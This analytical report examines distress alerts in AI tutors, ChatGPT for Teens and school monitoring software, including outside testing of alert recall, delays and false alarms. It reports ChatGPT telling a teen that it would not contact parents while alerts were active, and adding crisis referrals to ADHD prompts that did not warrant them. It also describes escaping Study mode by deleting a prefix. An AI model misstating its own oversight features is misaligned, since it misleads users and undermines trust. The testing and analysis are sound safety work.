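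Waiting also lets the system judge whole conversations, which the educators needed because pupils often push boundaries or play with the chatbot. This should reduce false alerts. If each pupil in a class of 30 sends ten messages, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of messages produces about three false alerts per lesson. With the same error rate, a detector that judged each conversation once would produce about one every three lessons. The real difference is probably smaller, because errors within a conversation tend to cluster and long texts may be harder to judge correctly. Still, a teacher who would probably soon ignore three alerts per lesson might tolerate one every few lessons.

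The chatbot's own faults also show more clearly in whole conversations. In tests by Park and colleagues, models gave risky help in 29.9% of single requests but in 53.6% of conversations where the simulated user adapted to each reply. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports that the model ranked third on isolated requests fell to eighth in continuing conversations.

Yeo's team has built a preliminary system in which a language model assesses pupils' chats against the new categories and notifies teachers of urgent cases. The system was being piloted when the paper appeared, and a second study was planned to measure its accuracy. The paper gives no precision or recall figures, and the ministry doesn't appear to have published any since. A ministry director's September letter in The Straits Times, *Schools guide students to use AI purposefully for learning* (2026),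 again described the chatbot's safeguards. It covers teacher activation, the cap and the prompts that encourage thinking, but not detection. According to the ministry's reply to Parliament, a national long-term study of children's AI use will start collecting data in 2027, but it will examine learning and wellbeing, not whether alerts work.

Yeo leaves two problems unsolved. Checking the alerts adds to teachers' work, and pupils who expect a teacher to read the chat may stop confiding in it, which would lower recall without anyone noticing. Other pupils may use the chat to tell a teacher something they can't say aloud.

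### Singlish, Tamil and spelling mistakes

A detector also has to recognise the language pupils use. Everyday Singaporean English, or Singlish, mixes English with Chinese, Malay and other languages. "Sian" can mean bored or weary, so a pupil who types "very sian" may be tired of the worksheet or of something much more serious. A filter that doesn't recognise the word can't flag that possibility.

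Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, describe a moderation classifier that GovTech built for this setting. They report F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The classifier averaged an F1 of 80.3% when the team trained it only on comments from Singaporean forums, and the same design averaged 45.3% when trained only on public English datasets. Combining the two sources gave 81.5%, only 1.2 points more than the Singaporean comments alone.

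On a set of Singlish messages, LionGuard 2 scored 88.1% and OpenAI's moderation classifier 64.0%. The comparison favours LionGuard 2 because the test uses the same risk categories as LionGuard 2. The team then added random misspellings, odd capitals and stray punctuation, all of which are common in ten-year-olds' typing. OpenAI's score fell to 52.2%, while LionGuard 2 lost only 1.5 points.

LionGuard 2 and OpenAI's classifier both did worse on Tamil, one of Singapore's official languages. LionGuard 2 scored 66.6%, below some of the commercial and open alternatives. OpenAI's classifier scored 7.4%, which means that either its precision or its recall was below 8%. Tan and colleagues tried to improve the scores by translating the training examples, but the scores fell. They suspect that the language model they used for translation softened the insults or missed their meaning.

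A school elsewhere can't simply adopt LionGuard 2, but it can copy the test. It could ask a few teachers to write 50 messages as their pupils would, in each language that pupils use, and ask the supplier how many the filter catches. This would still leave out most of Yeo's categories, because forum comments by adults contain plenty of hate and insults but probably little that resembles a child wondering whether they are a mistake.

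### A family story that may be a joke

Suppose an eleven-year-old is using the Learning Assistant to practise describing emotions and types that their father locked them out last night and they slept on the stairs. This may be true, a joke to amuse a classmate, or, in a composition lesson, just part of the composition.

A moderation classifier would probably give the message a low score, and the chatbot might steer the pupil back to the task. Worse, the chatbot might treat the story as good material and ask how cold the stairs felt.

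The educators in Yeo's paper wanted a system to separate real distress from mischief, but the paper doesn't list the cues they used, and nobody seems to have measured how well any cue works. One plausible cue is what the pupil was doing beforehand, since a joke is more likely after twenty minutes of nonsense than after steady work. Another is how the story develops. A joke tends to escalate because the pupil wants a reaction, while a true account is more likely to stay undramatic and return to a practical worry, such as what will happen tonight. If three pupils sitting together type the same story within five minutes, it's almost certainly a joke, but only a system that compares chats across the class would detect this.

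Persistence is an imperfect signal of whether a pupil is serious. One of the teachers in *MinorBench* observed that pranksters quickly get bored, so a pupil who drops the subject may have been joking. But a child who has just confided something and been told to get back on task will probably drop it too.

The best evidence may be what the teacher knows from outside the log, such as whether the task called for fiction, whether the pupil often invents things, and whether they came to school exhausted in yesterday's uniform.

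How sure does the teacher need to be? Let $p$ be the probability that the story is true, $C_m$ the cost of doing nothing if it is, and $C_f$ the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is better when $pC_m > (1-p)C_f$, which means when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If missing a true case is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary quiet word, the teacher should have that word whenever $p$ is above 1%. An official report about an innocent family is much more harmful. If missing a true case is only four times as bad as such a report, the threshold for reporting is 20%.

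Suppose that one in four such stories is true, and that pupils are three times as likely to clown about before telling an invented story as before telling a true one. If the pupil has been clowning about, the odds that the story is true fall from 1:3 to 1:9, a probability of 10%. The teacher should talk to the pupil but not yet file a report. These numbers are invented, but even if they were very different, signs of a joke should affect how far the school goes and seldom whether anyone asks the pupil about the story.

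A false alarm handled this way takes ten minutes and causes some embarrassment. Repeated false alarms do more harm, when the teacher stops opening alerts or the class learns that the chatbot alerts teachers to what students write. A missed case leaves a child in danger, and the child learns that telling someone changed nothing.

Another mistake is to notice the distress but involve the wrong adult. Arif and colleagues examined 65 replies to questions in which a parent or other relative might be causing the harm. Only 30.8% explicitly recommended an adult outside the situation, and 24.6% directed the child to a parent or relative without qualification. An alert system can make the same mistake. If the story about the stairs is true, an automatic message to the father's phone could be worse than no alert.

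## Distress alerts in ChatGPT for Teens, tested from outside

ChatGPT for Teens sends its distress alerts to parents. OpenAI launched it on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17, and it applies automatically when someone gives an age in that range or when OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. It's a consumer product that pupils use for schoolwork. According to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for "learning, information, skill-building, or productivity", a category broad enough to include looking up a recipe. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI presents the product as help outside the classroom and directs schools to a separate product, ChatGPT for Teachers. A school whose pupils do their homework with ChatGPT therefore hears about a distress alert only if a parent passes it on.

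### How an alert reaches a parent

The parent and the teenager must first link their accounts. Either can invite the other, who must accept, and either can end the link at any time, though the parent gets a message if the teenager ends it. OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists three grounds for an alert: a serious self-harm concern, behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating, and the closure of the teenager's account over conversations about violence.

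Software first flags possible harm, then passes the exchange to trained staff (Jackson, 2025, *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm*). For self-harm and disordered eating, these staff evaluate the case before any alert goes out. The parent then gets an email, text or push notification that names the type of concern but includes none of the conversation. According to the help page, alerts "are not real-time monitoring" and may miss some concerns.

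Even a perfect detector would miss most teenagers if few families linked their accounts. Let $a$ be the share of teenage users whom OpenAI treats as teenagers, $l$ the share of those with a linked parent, and $r$ the recall among linked accounts. Then

$$\text{recall among all teenage users} = a \times l \times r$$

If these three rates were 80%, 20% and 50% (invented figures), parents would hear about 8% of cases. On launch day, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked accounts. They also wrote that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't adopt them.

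The first factor may be low too. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as middle-school homework and locker combinations. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. Its replies acknowledged this, but the accounts never switched to the teen version.

### New accounts and long-running accounts

The Institute published its test of the alerts on 7 October 2026. The test was part of the assessment of more than 4,000 prompts. About half of the prompts were sent between 13 July and 17 August, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. Two longer runs used larger sets that psychiatrists had also judged in advance.

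To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account before the first conversation. They played four fictional teenagers: one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. Each conversation had a set length of under 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 30 minutes or 45 minutes, and two of the characters also had 60-minute conversations. The characters made explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges, but no alert arrived for any account.

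Alerts did arrive during the longer runs, in which testers worked through prompts on many conditions using a single account.

| Test | Amount of testing | Prompts warranting crisis help | Alerts | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch, one linked account, age 13 | 990 prompts over several weeks | 541 | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| After launch, another linked account, age 13 | 450 prompts | 251 | 2 | Both within the hour of testing on the topic |
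| After launch, more than a dozen new linked accounts | Under 5 to 60 minutes each | Explicit disclosures in every conversation | 0 | No alerts |

If each character had one conversation of each length, the new accounts held 18 conversations. By the formula used earlier for clean samples, 18 accounts without an alert would rule out a recall above about 15%, but only if every account could have produced one. Some may not have been able to, because OpenAI announced eating-disorder alerts at the launch but did not switch them on until 10 September. No eating-disorder conversation before that date could have produced an alert.

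### Why two alerts for 251 prompts is not a recall of 0.8%

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) does not establish that the alerts miss more than 99% of cases, even though two is less than 1% of 450. Dividing by the 251 prompts that warranted an alert gives 0.8%, which seems more careful but has the same faults.

The psychiatrists judged whether a reply should offer a crisis resource, not whether someone should tell the parents. Their prompts also covered conditions such as depression, mania, psychosis and substance use, none of which alone justifies an alert. One alert can also cover many messages. If a girl writes 60 messages about suicide in one evening, sending her parents one alert is better than sending 60.

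It makes more sense to count children and crises. The long-running account after launch represented one child with two kinds of crisis that the alerts are meant to cover, and the parent account received an alert for each, so recall was two out of two. The same run can yield a recall of 0.8% or 100%, depending on the unit counted, and neither figure is a good estimate of recall for other children.

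The new accounts are better evidence because each represented one child in one crisis that called for one alert. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, an evaluation for the Family Online Safety Institute, also used a simulated teen account to test the earlier controls.

Staged accounts can also measure false alarms, but only if some of them show no crisis. All the new accounts in this test disclosed a crisis, so a system that alerted parents to every conversation would have passed. A fuller test would add an account for a teenager writing a sad short story and another for one complaining about exams.

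Neither of the two alerts sent after the launch was repeated, although the testers kept discussing the same topics. Sending at most one alert per evening is sensible, but later conversations should still be able to trigger new ones, because the parent may miss the first email or the child may get worse a month later.

### When the clock starts

OpenAI told Tech Times UK that it had committed to sending alerts in under an hour once accounts are linked and it perceives a risk. Before the launch, the Institute measured the delay from the first disclosure. The two measurements can differ greatly. If the software takes three days to detect a problem and a reviewer then takes 40 minutes, the alert meets a one-hour target that starts at detection but reaches the parent more than three days after the disclosure. Time from disclosure is the better measure because it includes all the time the child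 spends without help.

An average time to alert would also be misleading, because it leaves out cases without an alert. The two alerts after the launch average less than an hour, even though other accounts produced no alert. It's better to report the share of cases in which an alert arrived within an hour, and within a day. For the new accounts, both shares were zero.

The alerts seem to have become faster. When OpenAI introduced them in autumn 2025, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported that parents could expect them hours after a flagged conversation. In Common Sense Media's tests that November, alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours and sometimes never came, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. In summer 2026 the delays were three hours and three days, and after the launch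 they were under an hour. But the 2026 figures come from only four alerts on two accounts.

The Institute compares this with AI mental-health apps designed for teenagers, where a similar disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. So a fast response is possible, but the comparison favors the apps because their users are much more likely to be in distress than someone who opens ChatGPT to revise for a chemistry test. With the same detector, a larger share of the apps' alerts would be real, which makes it easier to justify a phone call for each one.

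A parent also needs to know when the conversation took place, but neither alert after the launch included that time. Delays have ranged from under an hour to three days, so a parent can't tell from the email's timestamp whether the child was in danger last night or earlier in the week.

### Account history or a three-hour wait

The Institute concluded that alerts depend on a build-up of sensitive conversations and not on how serious any one of them is. If so, the alerts are likely to miss a child's first disclosure, when adults may not yet know that anything is wrong.

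When OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment, it told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, a wait it attributes to checks on the parent's identity. A spokesperson suggested that most of the tests might have ended before the controls were fully active, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story. The testers checked their records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. None had produced an alert, so the Institute stood by its conclusion.

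The strength of that reply depends on how many accounts had been linked for long enough, which the Institute's note describes only as "some" and "others". If there were 15 such accounts, getting no alerts from them would rule out a recall above about 18%, but if there were only three, a recall of 60% would still be compatible with the result.

The dates of the two later alerts fit poorly with the Institute's theory. It writes that they came from accounts with weeks of testing behind them, but the second testing window opened on 25 August and the self-harm alert is dated 28 August. Unless the testers had used that account before the launch, it had at most three days of history. The eating-disorder alert is dated 11 September, one day after OpenAI switched such alerts on. Both dates would fit a simpler rule, in which the system sends only one alert for each type of concern, soon after detecting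 it. But neither that rule nor a three-hour wait after linking explains the three-day delay before the launch.

The two groups also differ in that the emails came from a paid account, while the new accounts were free. It would be strange for OpenAI to offer paying families better alerts, but the test can't rule it out.

A fairly small experiment could decide between the explanations. Testers would create accounts of the same type with different histories: none, two weeks of homework questions, or two weeks of sensitive conversations. They would then link each to a parent and wait either one hour or two days before making the same explicit disclosure. If OpenAI is right, the accounts linked for two days should produce alerts whatever their history. If the Institute is right, only the accounts with sensitive histories should.

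The homework group matters because most pupils probably resemble it. The Institute suggests that a teenager with months of ordinary chats may be no better protected than a new user, but it didn't test such an account. The quickest check would be to leave new accounts linked for two days and then make the disclosure. If recall were really 80%, five such accounts would all fail to trigger an alert only about once in 3,000 tries.

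Testers should also keep watching for at least a week, since one alert took three days. They should vary the stories too, because a human reviewer at OpenAI who sees several new accounts from the San Francisco area with similar stories might suspect a test. There is no evidence that this happened, but such suspicion would lower the measured recall without affecting real children.

The wait is a problem even if OpenAI's explanation is correct. A parent may well link the accounts because something worried them that evening, and the first three hours then matter most. OpenAI added the requirement to its help page only after the test, so parents had no more reason than the testers to know about it.

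### What the teenager sees when no alert comes

When no alert goes out, ChatGPT's reply may be the only thing that directs the child to help. The testers ran the 201 warranted prompts on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23% overall, from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for depression. The share that included any medical or crisis resource fell from 77% to 74%, while the share that encouraged the child to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

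A change to the underlying model between the two rounds could explain these shifts equally well. The Institute also did not calculate how often its raters agreed. This hardly affects the alert counts, since recording whether an email arrived takes little interpretation. It matters more for the advance judgements, because other psychiatrists might have set a different threshold and produced different percentages.

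ChatGPT also included crisis resources too often. The experts thought none of the 30 prompts about ADHD warranted one, but 27 of the replies included one. A teenager who keeps getting referrals after mentioning poor concentration may not read one when they need it.

Before the launch, nearly every reply to a warranted prompt contained a question, often about whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. Reviewers need the answers to such questions to tell an emergency from a bad day, so fewer questions might mean fewer correct alerts, although nobody has measured this.

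In one conversation on a linked account, ChatGPT also wrote that it would not contact the user's parents, even though alerts were on. A child who believed this and then saw an alert arrive would have good reason not to confide in the chatbot again, and perhaps not in the school's AI tutor either.

### A homework signal without an effect

ChatGPT for Teens also shows a reminder when it detects that a pupil is trying to get an assignment done for them. The reminder offers Study mode, which gives hints and questions instead of answers. In 80 runs with Study mode off, the testers gave it either a set of problems on Pythagoras' theorem or a history writing task. Half the runs used an account for a 13-year-old and half used one for a 17-year-old. The reminder appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT still completed the assignment in every run, up from about 80% before the launch.

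The reminder detected shortcuts very well, with a recall of 91%. It had no effect on the result because the pupil could ignore it and neither the parent nor the teacher was told about it. If a supplier reported only how often its software recognised shortcuts, the reminder would look like a success.

Study mode was easy to escape. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study mode, but the setting works by putting "@study" in front of each message. A pupil who deleted that prefix once was back in ordinary ChatGPT for the rest of the chat, and it completed every assignment. Inside Study mode, a pop-up with a "Show me the answer" button appeared in 43% of replies to the younger account and 90% of replies to the older one. OpenAI says the choice gives teenagers agency over how they learn.

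The testers always wanted the answer, so their results show what a determined pupil can do rather than what most pupils choose to do. When they didn't press the button, ChatGPT usually took them through the work step by step. OpenAI could measure the reminder's real effect by withholding it from a random group of pupils and comparing how often each group got a finished assignment. That comparison wouldn't show whether getting the answer harms learning, which needs evidence from exams.

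OpenAI has published one figure of this kind for a different reminder, which suggests taking a break. Geo News reports that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where it appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many were about to stop anyway. The reminder seems to depend on the length of a single chat. The testers saw it twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in chats of more than 150 messages, and never in three-hour sessions split across several chats. A pupil who opens a new chat for each question could spend the whole evening on ChatGPT without seeing the reminder.

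### OpenAI's reasons for narrow alerts

OpenAI says that it tells parents about serious events while protecting teenagers' privacy, and that it prompts families to talk and find help in person. This is why the alerts contain so little. In a July 2026 update to *자녀 보호 기능 소개* (2025), the Korean edition of its parental controls announcement, OpenAI adds that alerts about violence are meant to be narrow and should not cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger.

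There are good arguments for this. A teenager who expects a parent to hear about every dark remark can unlink the account in a few seconds or move to another chatbot, and the parent then learns nothing more. False alarms are also a problem at OpenAI's scale. If a million teenagers had linked accounts and 0.1% of them triggered a false alert each week, 1,000 families a week would get a frightening message for no reason. School monitoring software already has a bad record on false alarms.

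Some children also need privacy from the parent who would receive the alert. One of the Institute's fictional teenagers lives with an abusive father. Each account can link to only one parent or guardian, so a working alert might have gone to him. A human reviewer could notice this, but the help page doesn't describe any other adult the system could contact. A school's safeguarding lead would be an obvious choice, but the product has no connection to the school.

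Privacy doesn't explain why the new accounts triggered no alerts, though. Under OpenAI's own rules, the alerts are meant for explicit statements about suicide, and telling a parent when the conversation took place would reveal very little more about it. The need to link accounts securely is a stronger reason. An OpenAI representative asked Tech Times UK to imagine the company connecting a teenager to the wrong parent or to "a bad actor". The checks are reasonable, but OpenAI could show the parent a clear message when alerts become active.

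OpenAI also argues that the product should not depend on alerts. At the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that the aim was to make the product safe even for families who don't use parental controls. That is the right aim because many families probably won't link their accounts, but many parents will still rely on the alerts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media saying that parents who believe the announcement will expect the chatbot to alert them if their child is in trouble.

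OpenAI responded to the test by changing its help page, which now states that alerts may not be possible for up to a few hours after linking. The Institute has asked for more, including the time of the conversation in each alert, a published account of what triggers one, and an expected delay. Publishing the exact triggers would show teenagers which words to avoid, so OpenAI has some reason to keep those vague. It has no such reason to withhold the number of linked accounts, the number of alerts it sends, or how long they take to arrive.

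## School-wide monitoring software, its false alarms and its leaks

OpenAI's alerts don't reach schools, but many schools have their own software that reads what pupils type into ChatGPT on a school laptop. Gaggle, Lightspeed Systems, GoGuardian and Securly all sell programs that scan pupils' online activity for signs of self-harm or violence, and all four now cover AI tools in some form. Such software is close to universal in American secondary schools. In *Hand in Hand*, a summer 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, 89% of teachers and 87% of students reported that their school monitors students' online activity. Because some districts have used the software for years, there are records of how its alerts turned out, while such records barely exist for AI tutors.

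### From a typed sentence to a phone call

*‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes how Gaggle works. An algorithm scans what pupils write or search for on a school device at any hour, and on a personal device whenever they log in to a school account. When it detects a possible problem, it sends a screenshot to a reviewer at Gaggle. If the reviewer thinks the problem might be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, by phone if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases where nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the child. About 1,500 districts with some 6 million pupils use Gaggle.

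According to *Beyond the Classroom* (2026), a law-journal post, Gaggle's first step is a filter that works partly by comparing text with a list of blocked words. The list includes profanity and references to self-harm, violence, bullying and drugs.

The other products follow a similar pattern. GoGuardian's Beacon alerts designated school staff. *Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety* (Route Fifty, 2024) describes a counsellor who received a call through Beacon because an elementary pupil had searched for "how to die". The child was curious and in no danger, but the counsellor still values the program because other alerts have let her intervene. Lightspeed Alert can react to text that a pupil never sends. A student journalist reported that two pupils at a Florida school typed a threat about a teacher and deleted it, and that adults came for them about five minutes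 later.

Human review is less common than Gaggle's procedure might suggest. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Twelve offered monitoring around the clock, wherever the pupil was, but only six described a team that reviews automated alerts. Websites are an imperfect guide, since the study counts Gaggle among the companies without reviewers, which conflicts with the press investigation and Gaggle's own statements.

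### Chats with AI on school devices

GoGuardian (2025) announced that Beacon now detects signs of self-harm or harm to others in chats on ChatGPT, Gemini and Talkie-AI. According to Lightspeed Systems' *Governing AI in Schools*, Lightspeed's alerts also work for Claude on the web, and a separate Lightspeed product records full conversations in ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. If these functions work as advertised, they give schools otherwise unavailable transcripts of what pupils ask consumer chatbots that the school did not choose.

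The monitoring companies' own counts suggest consumer chatbots produce most alerts. Gizmodo's *Monitoring Students’ Chatbot Conversations Is Big Business Now* reports Lightspeed figures in which Character.ai accounts for 45.9% of problematic interactions and ChatGPT for 37%. Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* reports 24,174 flagged prompts, 81% of them in ChatGPT and under 2% in Securly's own school chatbot. According to Education Week (2026), ChatGPT accounted for 42% of the interactions in Securly's data and Securly's chatbot for 28%. If both sets of figures describe the same traffic, Securly flagged ChatGPT interactions about 30 times as often as those in its own chatbot.

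This suggests that a district that monitors only its official AI tutor would miss most of the distress pupils express to AI on school devices. It would also miss whatever they type into their own phones. The difference doesn't establish that ChatGPT is 30 times as dangerous, because pupils probably use the school chatbot for set tasks in class and take their private troubles elsewhere.

Like moderation classifiers, these alerts don't detect sycophancy. Securly does look for one educational problem, which is students trying to get AI to complete school assignments. In its later count, *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days*, Securly put 92.8% of the conversations it deflected in this category. These counts don't show how many alerts were correct.

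### The unprotected records in Vancouver

Bryan and Lurye began their investigation by asking Vancouver Public Schools, in Washington state, what kind of content Gaggle flagged. The district's reply included links to screenshots Gaggle had saved. Officials didn't realise that the links worked without a password, and so gave the reporters almost 3,500 sensitive documents with pupils' names on them. Pupils had written about depression, suicide, addiction and eating disorders. The documents included poems, college essays and excerpts from role-play with AI chatbots.

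The district apologised, and Gaggle changed its system so that viewing a screenshot requires a login after 72 hours. Gaggle said it had already been working on this change. It lets people open the links without a login for the first three days because staff who receive alerts often read them on their phones late at night and need to respond quickly.

That would have prevented this leak, assuming the screenshots were more than three days old. But it leaves the records open when they are most likely to circulate, since anyone who receives a forwarded alert in those three days can read the pupil's words. A safer design would put the pupil's name and the level of urgency in the alert and require a login to read the text. In an emergency, Gaggle phones the school anyway.

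According to the records, the system flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in one year, about 10% of the district. At an arts school, it flagged about one in four. The arts school may have more pupils in distress, but its pupils also write more fiction. One of them had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene.

The three-year contract cost $328,036, roughly the price of one extra counsellor. That is about $5 per pupil per year, or $50 for each pupil who was the subject of an alert.

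### One alert in three

The clearest figures on accuracy come from Lawrence, Kansas. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports an Associated Press analysis of data that the agency obtained through a public records request. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. Treating these figures as exact gives

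$$\text{precision} = \frac{1200 - 800}{1200} \approx 33\%$$

The true figure is slightly higher, because the non-issues made up a little less than two-thirds. This works out to about 28 alerts a week, nine or ten of them real.

A precision of one third is better than the 15% in the earlier base-rate example, and it is more than enough to justify a quiet conversation with a pupil. But these alerts had presumably already passed Gaggle's human reviewers, so the algorithm alone was probably less precise. The figure also combines every kind of alert. Alerts about suicide may be right much more or much less often than alerts about nudity, so a school needs to know the precision of each kind.

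More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Removing all of them without losing a real case would raise precision only to about 40%. One former pupil said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health".

The school also decided what counted as a "non-issue". A pupil who insists that a message was a joke may be hiding something, and an official may count a swear word as a real violation. Recall is unknown, as it usually is.

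Other districts' counts can't fill the gap, because they don't measure the same thing.

| District | Period | Count | What is known about the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 incidents | Almost two-thirds non-issues |
| Vancouver, Washington | 1 year | Nearly 2,200 pupils | Many serious, many false; no overall rate |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 1 school year | Close to 1,000 alerts | 281 for suicide, 168 for harassment |
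| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | Nearly 500 alerts | 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases |

Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils, so its safety programme received about 1.2 alerts per 1,000 pupils a year, while Vancouver had alerts concerning 100 in every 1,000 pupils. Distress can't plausibly be 80 times as common in Vancouver, so Polk's programme probably received only the most serious alerts. Readers can learn very little about a district's pupils from its alert total unless the district specifies which alerts it counts.

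Lurye found that the monitoring companies do not disclose their false-alarm rates, so the public learns them only when a school tracks its own. Even then, getting the school's records can take a court case. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* describes a July 2026 order that followed a dispute over student journalists' request for records about the district's monitoring software.

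### When a false alarm reaches the police

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school account. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and when one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. The monitoring software Gaggle detected it, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she couldn't speak to her parents until the next day. A court then confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation.

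The alert was fast by the usual measures and correctly identified violent words, but it lacked the earlier part of the conversation. Tennessee had also passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves little room to talk to the student first. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment". His complaint about the school is fair, but Gaggle sells to districts in states with such laws and can foresee the result.

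The 72 cases in Polk County arose under a Florida law that allows involuntary mental-health examinations. They make up about 14% of the alerts. This share measures how often adults took drastic action, and some of the children may not have needed it. An attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember such an examination as traumatic.

Some false alarms do damage before any adult has made a decision. In Lawrence, Gaggle's software flagged photographs from an art class as possible nudity and deleted them from the pupils' Google Drives. The pupils could prove the mistake only because some had copies on their own devices. Officials later adjusted the settings.

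### Whether monitoring prevents suicide

Many staff believe that these products save lives, and some of the cases they cite are persuasive. A Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is in trouble until an alert arrives. Lawrence officials credit the technology with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In the Highline district near Seattle, a pupil who may have been trafficked asked for help by writing messages knowing that staff would read them through Gaggle.

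Nobody knows how many of these children would have got help anyway. Owasso's officials don't track whether the software works. *More Texas schools are investing in online student surveillance* (The Texas Tribune, 2022) quotes an official in San Marcos, Texas, who said that harm "was prevented" and that not knowing how much was "a good thing". A 2023 study by the research organisation RAND, quoted by Bryan and Lurye, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

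The strongest evidence in favour is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a preprint from April 2025. It compares youth suicide rates in 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 counties without it. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison counties ($C$) from the change in the Beacon counties ($B$):

$$\text{effect} = (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

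The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate in the Beacon counties was 26.4% lower, and the gap remained significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

The gap is an effect of Beacon only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That is doubtful, because a district that buys suicide-prevention software may also be hiring counsellors or training staff, and the pandemic affected different places differently. The gap is also suspiciously large. If Beacon covered half of a county's young people and did nothing for the rest, the rate among those it covered would have to fall by 53% to produce this gap, although many of them would never have typed a warning on a school device. The preprint states that "causal inferences are limited". GoGuardian repeats that caution in its summary of the study, but also describes the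 analysis as its own work ("We analyzed"), so the analysis may not be independent.

The companies' other figures are much weaker. GoGuardian claims that Beacon has "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm", but according to its own footnote, 18,623 is the number of at-risk students about whom Beacon notified schools. The claim is true only if every alert was right, every student would otherwise have come to harm, and every intervention worked. GoGuardian also cites a Missouri district that had no suicides in four years after a period of very high rates. But suicides in a single district are rare enough that a period of very high rates is usually followed by one with lower rates, and this district introduced community programmes at the same time.

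There is better evidence that online activity contains early signals. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (2021) used data from Bark, another monitoring company, and found that some kinds of online activity tended to precede severe alerts. But the outcome it measured was itself an alert, so the study can't show that anyone prevented a suicide.

A district could learn more by introducing the software in randomly chosen schools first and comparing emergency visits for self-harm among their students with those at the other schools. These visits are more common than suicides and can be counted without relying on the software. Both groups would need enough counsellors, because more alerts won't improve prevention without people to act on them, as RAND's Benjamin Boudreaux told Bryan and Lurye.

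### Pupils who stop writing

Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period, when she learned about Gaggle. "I was too scared to be curious," she told the reporters. In Lawrence, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database, pupils ask one another, "Will this get Gaggled?" The Vancouver counsellor who praised the alerts also said that pupils find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them.

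This chilling effect also distorts the monitoring data. Suppose 60 pupils in distress write about it on school devices and the software detects 80% of them, producing 48 real alerts. If half of the 60 stop writing, the alerts fall to 24, although the software still detects 80% of those who write. A district that looked only at its dashboard might conclude that its pupils were happier, when in fact it was missing more of those in distress.

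Gay and transgender pupils face a particular risk, because the software can out them. In the Vancouver records, it had potentially outed at least six pupils to school staff. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had outed a pupil to an unsupportive family. Durham's staff had mostly found Gaggle helpful, but the board voted to stop using it in 2023.

In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Off Task* (2023), 19% of students at monitored schools reported that the technology had outed them or someone they knew. The share of students outed must be much lower, because a whole year group can know of the same case. But few of these cases would appear in a school's count of false alarms, since the alert that outed a student may have been correct about self-harm.

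### Monitoring as a source of incidents

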